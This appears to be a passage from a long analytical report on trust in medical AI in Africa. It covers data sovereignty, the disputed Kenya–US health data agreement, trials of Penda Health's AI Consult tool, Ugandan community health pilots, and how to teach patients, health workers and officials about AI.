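Once the questions were collected, staff removed duplicates and identifying details. In Kenya, they also tagged each case with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms. Local clinicians and several language models then answered the same questions. In Kenya, three panels of two experts judged the answers to 500 of the questions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. PATH recommends storing the data with controlled access and backups, and sharing versions without personal details in open repositories.

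This procedure follows much of the experts' advice. Local health workers decided which problems appeared in the data, and local clinicians decided what counted as a good answer. But the consent forms cover the people who contribute, while many of the scenarios are about their patients. A typed summary of a common illness probably does little harm, but a photograph or voice recording is harder to anonymize, so the patient should have to agree to its use.

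The playbook also seems to give no guidance on what to pay contributors, although the experts listed underpaying the people who label data as a bad practice. If the van's provider pays radiographers for each X-ray they label, it rewards speed. An hourly wage, with a second reader checking a sample of the images, would be safer. *Designing Trust* also gives no measurements of whether the process made anyone trust the resulting tools more.

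### Data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Data sovereignty is the claim of a people or state to decide how data about them are stored, shared and used. A public health researcher in Kenya told Asiedu and colleagues that Africa needs "our own data storage units" so that algorithms built from the data will benefit local communities. Asiedu and colleagues agree and call for funding for local data centres and computing.

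Storing data locally helps, but it does not guarantee local control. American law can require an American company to hand over data that it controls, even if the server is in Nairobi. A ministry may have more control over encrypted data in a foreign data centre if only the ministry holds the keys. In practice, sovereignty requires that someone local can refuse a request for the data, see a record of everyone who has used them and cut off a user who breaks the terms. It also requires people with the skills to do this, who may be harder to pay for than a server.

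The CARE principles are the best-known statement of what a people might demand. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published them in 2019 in response to the earlier FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but leaves open who decides on sharing and who gains from it, which the four CARE principles address. Suppose the van also serves an Indigenous community of herders.

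- **Collective benefit** means that the herders as a group should gain from the data. Better software for a city hospital would not be enough.
- **Authority to control** means that the herders' own institutions help to govern the data, and can see them and use them for their own planning.
- **Responsibility** means that the provider has to show how it is supporting the community, for example by training herders to analyse the results and by working in their language.
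- **Ethics** means judging harms and benefits by the community's values, including harms from future uses. A published map of tuberculosis cases might lead traders to avoid the herders' cattle, even if it names nobody.

Individual consent would not solve the problem with the map, because one person's agreement can expose the whole group. But if the group alone decides, elders might agree to share the records of someone who objects. So the provider should require both the community's approval and the individual's consent. CARE also doesn't settle who speaks for the community, so local elites could take over the decisions, as they could in any other form of community involvement.

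### Local branding and local control

Handing over control is hard, and a provider may try to look local instead. Asiedu and colleagues tested the effect of appearing local in their survey of mostly young, well-educated Africans. They described a project that was collecting data to develop AI tools. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read that an international organisation called HealthMax ran it, and the other half read that it was run by HealthMax Afrique, an organisation based in their own country.

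56% of those who read about the international organisation rated privacy concerns high or very high, compared with 46% of those who read about the local one. The groups contained 335 and 337 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from about 2.5 to 17.5 points. The local version probably reduced concern, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The gap could also be due to chance. If the branding had made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about 1 in 100 comparisons. But respondents rated the project on eight qualities, and this was the largest gap among the four negative ones. With eight comparisons, the probability of at least one gap this large by chance could be as high as 8%.

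Ratings of colonialism and exploitation did not differ significantly between the two versions, which fits the idea that people do not judge who will profit from a project by its name. Branding may still affect these ratings, since a real difference of five points could easily go undetected in groups of this size. Positive ratings were about 5% higher on average for the local version, and people viewed both projects favourably overall.

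The experiment tested the effect of a local name and description. Respondents did not learn who owned HealthMax Afrique, where it kept the data or who could stop the project. A foreign company could therefore reduce people's privacy concerns by opening a local subsidiary and changing nothing else, which would raise trust without making the company more trustworthy. An experiment on sovereignty would keep the name the same and vary who can refuse a use of the data.

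### Whose data trains and tests the model

Experts in *Nteasee* often worried that models trained on Western patients would work badly in Africa. Representative data might fix this and also increase trust. The best evidence on trust comes from drug trials in the United States, where Black patients are often missing.

*Representation and Extrapolation* (Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple model of how people apply evidence. In the model, the benefit people expect for a group depends on the average benefit in the trial and the group's share of the participants. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average. A doctor might expect a drop of 5 points for a Black patient if 1% of the participants were Black, and 9 points if 15% were.

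They then tested the idea in survey experiments with doctors and patients. Doctors who treat Black patients were more willing to prescribe a drug if its trial had a representative sample, and the effect was large enough to close the observed gaps in prescribing new medicines. Black patients also changed their beliefs about the drug more when the sample was representative, which narrowed the gap between Black and white patients' beliefs about whether it would work as described.

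For AI, this supports using representative test data more strongly than it supports using representative training data. A drug trial, like a software test, measures how well the finished product works, while training data are more like a drug's ingredients. A model trained mostly on foreign X-rays might pass a good local test that a model trained on local X-rays would fail. Patients may not react much to training data either. In the experiment by Bracic and colleagues, telling people that a dataset was unrepresentative made little difference to their choices.

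Clinicians seem to reason from similarity to their own patients when they judge AI. Asiedu and colleagues asked the clinicians among their experts to imagine a foreign diagnostic tool with three limitations. Nine were most concerned that it performed worse for African Americans, whom most of them considered similar to their own patients. Four were most concerned that it needed past health records, which many clinics keep on paper. The clinicians were least concerned that its training images came from a different device.

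A test sample can match the population and still contain too few people from a small group. Suppose 100 people in the van's test have tuberculosis, ten of them are herders, and the software finds nine of those ten. Its true detection rate for herders could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it found 90 of 100 herders with tuberculosis, the range would be about 82% to 95%. The provider should therefore recruit more herders than their share of the population and report their results separately.

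That will cost more. According to Alsan and colleagues, people who have gained more from past medical advances are cheaper to enrol in new research, so the same groups continue to supply the evidence. The Rwandan dataset had a similar problem because it drew on districts that already had phones.

### Kenya's dispute with the United States

Governments can also agree to share data on their citizens' behalf. On 4 December 2025, Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health agreement. *Kenya-US Health Cooperation Deal Worth Ksh 207 Billion Now Takes Effect* (Kamau, 2026) reports that it was worth $1.6 billion and covered HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, maternal health and outbreaks. Kenya also agreed to spend more of its own money on health, which is probably why some reports give the total as $2.5 billion. Although the agreement was not an AI project, an AI developer that wanted Kenyan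 records would face the same objections that it did.

*Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (2025) describes the agreement's data-sharing duties as extensive and argues that they raise basic questions about privacy, consent and accountability. According to JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), opponents complained that the government had signed without public participation or parliamentary approval, and the text was still not public when the argument began.

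The first court order came within a week. On 11 December the High Court suspended the parts of the agreement that allowed the transfer of Kenyans' medical data, after the Consumers Federation of Kenya asked it to block any such transfer, according to Capital Business' *High Court Suspends $1.6bn Kenya–US Health Cooperation Framework Over Data Privacy Concerns* (2025). The petition argued that the harm would be irreversible, the Kenyan newspaper Nation reported. The health minister, Aden Duale, replied that the agreement upheld Kenya's sovereignty and data protection laws, as allAfrica's *MOH Vows Full Disclosure in Court to Defend Suspended Health Data Deal* (2025) reports. On 19 December a second judge halted the whole agreement in response to a senator's petition, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025).

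The Court of Appeal set aside the order of 19 December because stopping the programme could disrupt immunisation and the treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). That report dates from October 2026, but Kamau wrote in June that the appeal court had already lifted a block and the agreement had taken effect, so it is unclear when payments began.

The High Court gave its full judgment on 8 December 2026. Judge Patricia Nyaundi ruled the agreement void because the process behind it breached Article 10 of the constitution, which covers principles of governance such as public participation and transparency. She also found the data-sharing agreement unconstitutional, according to Channel Africa's *Kenyan court declares $1.6 bln US health pact unconstitutional*. The ruling took effect immediately, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports, though the government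 could still appeal.

Both sides could claim to be defending sovereignty. The government had exercised the state's right to decide about the data, while its opponents argued that the people had been given no say. A provider with a ministry's signature should therefore not assume it has the public's consent. It should also keep data terms separate from money for treatment. The order of 11 December blocked only the data transfers, but the later rulings applied to the whole agreement, so a dispute over patients' records came to involve their medicines too. Tying the two together also makes it harder for a country to refuse the data terms, much as a patient who needs an X-ray will find it hard to refuse to share the image.

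In November the American envoy Carla Benini defended the agreement by saying that the patient data were anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). How well this protects patients depends on which details remain after names are removed. If a record lists a patient's village, sex, exact age and diagnosis, a neighbour could identify her, because a village of 1,000 people may have about eight women aged 34 and perhaps only one with tuberculosis. If the record instead gave her age as 30 to 39 and named only her district of 200,000 people, she might be one of 45 matching patients. Even perfect anonymisation would not settle who controls the data or who profits from them.

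### Sovereignty against open data

Some experts who wanted better data for Africa favoured making them widely available. A head of engineering in South Africa told Asiedu and colleagues that the open data movement could help build better datasets. A telemedicine researcher in Nigeria wanted researchers to have access to anonymised medical data. PATH argues that open datasets prevent teams from repeating expensive work and give more people a chance to build AI.

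These gains are real, particularly for small African teams that can't afford to collect their own data. Open data also lets outsiders check a provider's claims. If only the van's provider has local X-rays, others can't easily test whether a rival's software would catch more cases.

The main objection to open data is that a community can refuse new requests but can't recall copies that strangers have already downloaded. The companies best able to exploit open data are also usually the richest, and they may sell the resulting product back to the places that supplied the data. Strict data sovereignty has drawbacks too. If every district demands its own approval process, researchers may go back to using foreign data, and a ministry can cite sovereignty to hide embarrassing results.

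How open health data should be depends on the type of data. District totals can usually be open, as can invented cases and carefully checked questions like those from PATH's nurses. Patients' X-rays and records should stay in a secure system where approved researchers run analyses and take away only the results, which is roughly what English ministers promised in 2021. This is slower than downloading the data, and someone has to pay for it, but it lets outsiders test a model without giving them the records.

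Some test questions also need to stay private. If the whole set is public, developers may train their models on it, by accident or on purpose, and a high score will then be weak evidence that a model performs well. A team could publish most of its questions and keep several hundred private for testing new models.

### Returning the benefits

Benefit sharing means giving people part of what is gained from their data. One Nigerian doctor told Asiedu and colleagues that people whose data help to develop an algorithm should benefit from it, because there is so much mistrust. None of the studies here tested whether benefit sharing makes people trust a tool more, so the main argument for it is fairness.

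Paying each person rarely works well. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people in the district let the provider train software on their X-rays, and that the provider later sells a million readings a year at $1 each. A 2% royalty would bring in $20,000 a year, or $2 per person, and much of that would be spent on finding people and paying them. The same $20,000 could buy laboratory supplies that everyone uses. A free licence for the software might be worth more, since the district would save $40,000 a year if it screens 40,000 people, and residents could easily check that they were getting this benefit. But the licence would be worth nothing if the van stopped running, so the agreement should let the district hospital use the software too.

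Payments made when data is collected need more care, because a large payment can pressure poor people into agreeing to something they would otherwise refuse. The experts wanted compensation for the use of data but also warned against coercion. The provider can cover travel and lost earnings for everyone who comes, including people who then don't allow their X-rays to be used for training.

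## Designing and introducing a tool with clinicians

Many patients encounter medical AI only through a clinician, and a clinician who finds a tool slow, late or wrong will soon stop reading its advice. Patients notice such doubts, as they did in Rwanda when staff at their own clinics were unsure about Babyl. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that clinicians will keep using a tool. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Wong, 2026) reports on interviews with 21 people who develop health AI in poorer countries, one of whom described a model with accuracy scores of 99% whose usefulness was "just not that much".

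AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health in Kenya, is an unusually well-documented attempt to do better. Penda is a social enterprise that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a licensed non-physician clinician with three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Clinical officers deliver much of Kenya's primary care, often without a senior colleague to ask.

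### Green, yellow and red

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a clinical decision support tool built into Penda's electronic records. When a clinical officer finishes typing in one of the main fields, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends everything written so far to an OpenAI language model, along with instructions about Penda's clinics and Kenyan treatment guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

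Green means the model found no problem, and the officer sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the officer can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and a pop-up appears that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can still leave the decision unchanged. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient didn't need.

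An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases, rated 85 of the answers at least 4 out of 5 and found none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda rebuilt it to run in the background of every visit.

### What clinicians' feedback changed

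Penda first considered checking a visit when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda moved the checks to when a clinician left a field. But acknowledging an old red alert also counted as leaving a field, so the software checked half-written notes, found them incomplete and produced another red alert. Engineers fixed this before the launch.

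The thresholds for each colour took longer to settle. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always trigger a red alert, because a clinician can't examine a patient properly without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but recording all of them would have changed clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

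A more lenient alert threshold can lead to more corrected errors if clinicians take the remaining alerts seriously. Suppose 10 of every 100 visits contain a serious error. A strict setting turns 60 visits red, including all ten with errors, but clinicians get tired of the pop-ups and act on a third of them, correcting about three errors. A lenient setting turns 20 visits red and misses two of the errors, but clinicians act on nine in ten alerts and correct about seven errors.

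The tool became too slow after the launch, when so many people were using it at once that its advice arrived too late to use. Penda's staff saw this while watching clinicians at work in every clinic, and engineers rewrote the code until an answer took less than three seconds on average. Clinicians also took part in surveys and online discussions, which led Penda to stop the tool from recommending tests that its clinics didn't have. Penda added the green tick late in the process, because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was still coming.

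Korom and colleagues call this co-design, but on the IAP2 scale it looks more like "involve" than "collaborate". Penda's quality team wrote the specification, and frontline clinicians strongly influenced how the tool behaved. The clinicians don't seem to have had a say in whether Penda adopted it or whether managers would track their responses to it.

### Coaching, measurement and recognition

In late January 2025, Penda gave half of its clinicians the new version and some initial training. A month later, these clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved nearly as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Managers reviewed the alerts, judged most of them sound, and in March began a more active introduction in three parts.

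The first was personal support. Penda chose a high-performing clinician at each clinic as a peer champion. The champions and branch managers explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached colleagues one to one. At teaching sessions, staff discussed real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for an alert to help.

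The second part was measuring what Penda calls the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a cold and gets a red alert. If she removes the drug, the software checks again and probably returns green or yellow. If she acknowledges the alert but keeps the drug, the visit counts as left in red. Penda told each clinician their rate and which tenth of colleagues it fell in. Many were surprised by where they ranked.

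The third was recognition. Managers praised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

Penda could calculate the same rate for clinicians without the tool, because the software silently checked their visits and recorded the colours it would have displayed. Both groups started at 35–40%. The rate fell to 20% among users and stayed near 40% among the others. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell among users, from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool. The clinicians may also have been learning what to write to avoid a pop-up.

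The left in red rate measures how much clinicians rely on the tool, but calibrated trust also depends on whether the alerts are right. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. So a red alert for treatment deserved attention, but a green tick didn't rule out an error. Physicians found errors in the choice of tests in about 30% of visits whatever the colour, although the figure for red is rough because few visits ended that way. A clinician with calibrated trust would therefore take a red alert about treatment more seriously than one about tests, but the left in red rate counts both the same.

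### How much the support contributed

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. (The two groups' published sizes add up to 39,579, so one of these figures is probably a mistake.) Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians in each clinic got the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

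The table shows the relative reduction in errors (with 95% confidence intervals) among clinicians with the tool, separately for the periods before and after active support began.

| Type of error | Before active support (30 January to 28 February) | With active support (1 March to 18 April) |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
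| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the later result, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, or one fewer for every 14 patients.

The comparison can't isolate how much coaching contributed to the tripling of the effect on treatment, though Korom and colleagues treat the change as evidence for active support. The software was improving at the same time. During the first month, engineers were still making it faster and adjusting its thresholds, and red alerts did not appear reliably. Clinicians also had more practice with the tool by March, and some would have got better at using it without a coach.

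Chance is another possible explanation, since the intervals for the two periods overlap. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives p-values of about 0.07 for the change in treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for the change in history-taking is just below it, at about 0.04. The effect on the choice of tests went slightly the other way.

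Above all, Penda randomised access to the tool but not the coaching, which every user got at the same time. To measure the coaching's effect, Penda would have needed to give all its clinics the same finished software and randomly choose which ones received coaching first.

The comparison between users and non-users is much stronger because of the randomisation, but it also has weaknesses. The physicians judged only the clinicians' notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent errors it prevented may therefore have been failures to record good care. Where two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians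 had the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI's role is another reason for caution. The company made the underlying model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had used AI Consult, so they would have struggled to favour it deliberately. But OpenAI and Penda would both benefit from a good result, which made a trial led by other researchers valuable.

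### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on that trial, which ran in Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

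The trial used cluster randomisation, in which researchers randomly assign whole groups of people instead of individuals. Each group consisted of one clinical officer's patients. Switching the tool on and off between patients would have made little sense, because officers could still apply what they had learned from it when it was off. But patients of the same officer tend to get similar care, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. A trial like this therefore needs more patients than one that randomises individuals.

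Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the notes of officers who had the tool. The odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for the diagnosis, for the treatment plan and for the completeness of the notes.

Patients did not clearly do better with the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, they estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Adjustment can reverse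 the direction of a result when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics, and one clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but only 9% of the others. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

Several things could explain why patients were not clearly healthier even though the notes improved. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover anyway. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect the model's writing rather than a change in care. The trial found no difference in how often feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, so its standards were already high. A public clinic with weaker care might gain more, but it would first need electronic records and a reliable connection.

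The trial at Penda added no incentives to use the tool. Of the 1,000 red alerts that the physicians reviewed, officers followed the advice fully in only 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. More coaching might have made the tool more effective, but the trial didn't test this. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics. Many officers who now had to work without AI Consult had probably used it for weeks, and anything they had learned from it would have made the two groups more alike.

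### Whether patients still trusted their clinicians

When the trial was published, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, said that AI could enter real clinics "without undermining patient trust or clinician autonomy" (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). The evidence on patients is weaker than his statement suggests.

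Researchers interviewed 826 patients on the day of their visit about how well the clinician had communicated, how thorough the visit had seemed and how satisfied they were. The median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups. But satisfaction is not the same as trust, because a patient can be pleased with a friendly clinician and still throw away the prescription.

Patients' loyalty to a clinic can also be a misleading measure of how good its care is. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. A tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care while making some patients less satisfied.

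The larger problem is that patients never saw the tool. Agweyu and colleagues told everyone who joined that AI software would assist clinicians, but not which group they were in. Patients in both groups therefore had the same information about AI and had visits that looked alike. The equal scores suggest that the tool didn't make clinicians noticeably colder or more distracted, but they can't show how patients would react to seeing a red warning on the screen or hearing a clinician explain that software had flagged a possible problem with the diagnosis.

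Of 10,913 eligible patients, only 322 (3%) declined to take part after hearing about the study and its use of AI. This may not mean the rest were comfortable with AI. They were ill and already at the clinic, and declining may not have kept AI out of their care, because Penda switched the tool on for particular clinicians rather than particular patients.

Not telling patients about the tool may also damage their trust later. Participants in the Michigan discussions were uneasy about doctors using AI without telling them, and a patient who finds out afterwards may wonder what else the clinic has left out. A clinic could test the effect of telling patients by choosing at random which ones hear a short explanation during the visit, such as "the computer checks my work, and I decide". It could then compare how many in each group collect their medicines and return for follow-up.

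### Agreement with Uganda's village health teams

Outside clinics, the people who use a tool may have much less training than a clinical officer. Uganda's village health teams are community health workers whose duties include looking for feverish illness in their neighbourhoods. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, August 2026) reported that the results of an AI-assisted system for tracking such illness in four districts had agreed closely with the teams' judgments.

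This is encouraging for adoption by the teams, because workers would quickly lose patience with a tool that kept contradicting them for no good reason. But agreement does not prove accuracy, since the workers and the software can be wrong together. Suppose 200 of 1,000 feverish children have malaria, and the worker and the software both miss the same 40. They could agree on every child and still leave one in five infected children untreated. Agreement can also be high by chance when most answers are the same. Two readers who each call 10% of tests positive at random will agree 82% of the time.

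The workers' answers are a weak standard in any case. *Accuracy of recording of malaria rapid diagnostic test results* (Soebiyanto, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of routinely reported malaria tests in Uganda as unclear. To measure it, the researchers photographed each test as soon as a health worker had read it and had an outside panel read the photograph. A similar panel would make the pilot's result much more informative.

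Independent panels can find faults that go unnoticed when workers and software make the same mistake. HealthPulse AI is an app that reads photographs of malaria tests. Medic (2025), a non-profit, announced plans to build it into the software that community health workers use in Kenya and Uganda, and this project may be connected to the pilot. *Evaluating the performance of an artificial intelligence based...* (2025) compared the app with a trained panel and found strong agreement overall. But when the line on a test was faint, the odds that the app would recognise a positive result were about 98% lower. People also find faint lines hard to read, so a worker and the app are most likely to make the same mistake on these tests.

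A pilot can see whether workers trust the software by looking at cases where their answers differ from its answers. It should record each worker's answer before revealing the software's, then record whether the worker changes it and which answer was right. Agreement doesn't show trust, because a worker who reached the same answer separately hasn't relied on the software, and one who saw its answer first may have copied it.

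Families' trust is a separate matter. Another Ugandan project gives village health teams an AI tool for tuberculosis screening in four local languages. Its leader believes the tool has made the teams more credible in their communities, according to APA News' *Uganda introduces AI powered TB screening technology*. That could well be true, but it is the impression of someone with a stake in the project. If people do trust the teams more because of the tool, its mistakes could also reduce that trust.

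### When coaching becomes pressure to comply

Penda's clinicians formally keep the final decision on every patient. But a clinician may feel less free to override the software if she knows that a manager sees how often she does so and how she ranks against her colleagues.

There is a good case for putting some pressure on clinicians to follow the tool's advice. In the first month of Penda's rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the later trial, the physicians rated 92% of 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but they judged the officers' decision about whether to follow it justified in only 284 cases. At most 82 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved advice that the physicians rated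 neutral or worse, so most were probably failures to follow good advice. Clinicians at Penda seem to have trusted the tool too little more often than too much, so coaching them to follow it more often should help patients on average.

However, the physicians rated 4.2% of the advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If about 35% of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits produce a red alert, as among users at the end of the 2025 study, nearly 6,000 visits a year would involve questionable advice. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies. Because some of the advice is questionable, a clinician who never overrides an alert is not using the tool perfectly. By the end of the 2025 study, at least a tenth of users had reduced their "left in red" rate to zero.

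One clinician complained that the tool kept giving red alerts for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If the injection was right, he could give it and accept a worse score, prescribe tablets that the patient would vomit up, or reword the notes until the alert disappeared. Ranking clinicians by score rewards the last two choices, and it puts someone in the bottom tenth every month even if everyone has made good decisions.

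Korom and colleagues recognise that a high rate of alerts not acted on can mean that clinicians aren't seeing them, aren't reading them or have decided against them. Clinicians who don't see the alerts need an engineer's help, while those who don't read them may need coaching. If clinicians override alerts for good reasons, they may have found a fault in the tool, and managers should thank them and correct the instructions.

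Coaching can become pressure if that last clinician's justified overrides count against her, or if the score affects her pay, promotion or contract, because the final decision is then no longer fully hers. Korom and colleagues mention praise and coaching but no penalties. Even so, the clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved at first and then slipped back towards the end, which suggests that comparison with colleagues stops motivating some people and may put them off. The anonymous survey may have missed any resentment. All 36 respondents thought that the tool improved care, but the other 21 users did not reply, and they may include those who disliked it.

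A fairer measure would be the share of red alerts that a clinician handled correctly, by following good advice or rejecting bad advice. The trial's physicians judged about 1,000 alerts this way, so it is feasible, though expensive. A clinic network could have senior clinicians review a random 50 alerts a month, without seeing the treating clinicians' names, and use the results for coaching. It could also let clinicians record a reason when they override an alert, and leave those visits out of the score unless a reviewer disagrees. Recording reasons would add time to consultations that may already have grown longer. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each patient, against 13.0 for the others, although in the later trial the figure was 11 minutes in both groups.

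Penda's training sessions featured clinicians who had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Adding cases in which a clinician was right to reject an alert would teach people when not to rely on the tool, and would make it easier for a junior officer to override it. Clinicians may lose that skill if they don't use it. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated advice could erode clinicians' own abilities, and a clinician who has stopped questioning the alerts is unlikely to notice if a new version of the model starts giving worse ones.

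## Teaching patients, health workers and officials about medical AI

A clinician needs to know how the software tends to fail in order to reject a bad alert. Most people who use medical AI or receive care that involves it have never been taught this. Many experts propose teaching them, but the proposals often mix persuading people that AI has advantages with helping them judge its benefits and risks.

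### Persuading people and helping them judge

In *Nteasee*, one Kenyan expert told Asiedu and colleagues that the public should hear about AI's advantages, while another wanted people to learn about its risks as well. Most of the other calls for awareness campaigns in the interviews were meant to speed up adoption. One expert in Uganda, for example, wanted medical schools to teach AI so that doctors could make full use of it.

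Asiedu and colleagues ask, with good reason, for teaching about AI's opportunities, its possible harms and the ways it fails. Most people in their survey did not expect an AI tool to work better or worse for them than for others, while 71% of the experts thought performance was likely to vary with every characteristic on a list that included literacy, language and rural location. Honest teaching would probably lower trust in AI among the people surveyed.

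The two aims also need different measures of success. Suppose a district has one app that reads malaria tests well and another that gives poor advice about rashes. A persuasive campaign would lead people to use both apps more, while a good lesson would lead them to use the malaria app more and the rash app less. Total use might then stay the same, so a provider that tracked only that figure would think the lesson had failed.

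Persuasion is sometimes justified. If villagers avoid an X-ray van that gives accurate results because of a rumour that it reports people to the police, correcting the rumour helps them. But the provider needs evidence that the results are accurate before trying to persuade people to use the van.

### What each group needs to be able to do

Patients need to know when their care involves AI, what they may refuse and where to complain, but not how the software learns. Many don't know when AI is being used. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports a survey of 313 patients in an American health system that serves many poor people. Although 84% were familiar with commercial AI, fewer than half recognised that AI is used in medical decision support.

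At the tuberculosis van, a nurse could tell patients what they need to know in half a minute: "A computer reads your X-ray first. You can ask for a person to read it instead. If you are unhappy with anything, ring this number at the district health office." Everything the nurse says has to be true. If it would take a month for a radiologist to read the X-ray, a patient who can't wait that long has no real choice, and the nurse should tell her so.

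The best time to teach people about medical AI is before they fall ill. *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Duong, Plage and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 34 people in Queensland, Australia. One participant explained why a patient would agree to anything a hospital asked about using data for AI: "I just want to feel better again." A village meeting or radio programme can reach people while they still have the patience to ask questions, and a nurse can repeat the main points later.

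Health workers need to recognise the typical errors of the tool they use and to practise overriding it. A nurse who knows, for example, that her app often misses faint lines on malaria tests is better prepared to judge when to doubt its answer than one who has only been warned that AI makes mistakes.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%. These results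 suggest that people with little training need the most practice at disagreeing with a tool's suggestions. The figures don't predict error rates in a clinic, because the suggestions came from the researchers rather than a real product, and few products on sale would be wrong so often.

Officials need to know how to read a validation study, which tests how well a tool performs, and how to turn what they learn into contract terms. Suppose a company reports that its tuberculosis software is 94% accurate. In its test of 500 X-rays, half from people with the disease, the software caught 225 of the 250 cases and wrongly flagged 5 of the 250 healthy people, so 98% of the people it flagged were ill. Now suppose the ministry screens 10,000 villagers, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. At the same error rates, the software would catch 90 cases and wrongly flag 198 healthy people, so only 31% of those it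 flagged would be ill. Software that cleared everyone in these villages would be 99% accurate but would miss all 100 cases.

An official who has worked through this example will ask who was in the test and how many cases the software missed. The next exercise could be to fill in a blank accuracy clause in a draft contract. A good answer would state how many missed cases and false alarms among local people the ministry will accept, who will count them, and whether the company has to repeat the test when it updates the software.

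### A one-day session for community health workers

PATH's *Community Health Worker Foundational Digital Literacy Framework*, based on consultations across Africa, lists AI awareness among the skills community health workers need, alongside more basic ones such as operating a device. A worker who struggles to take a clear photograph should learn to do so before learning about AI.

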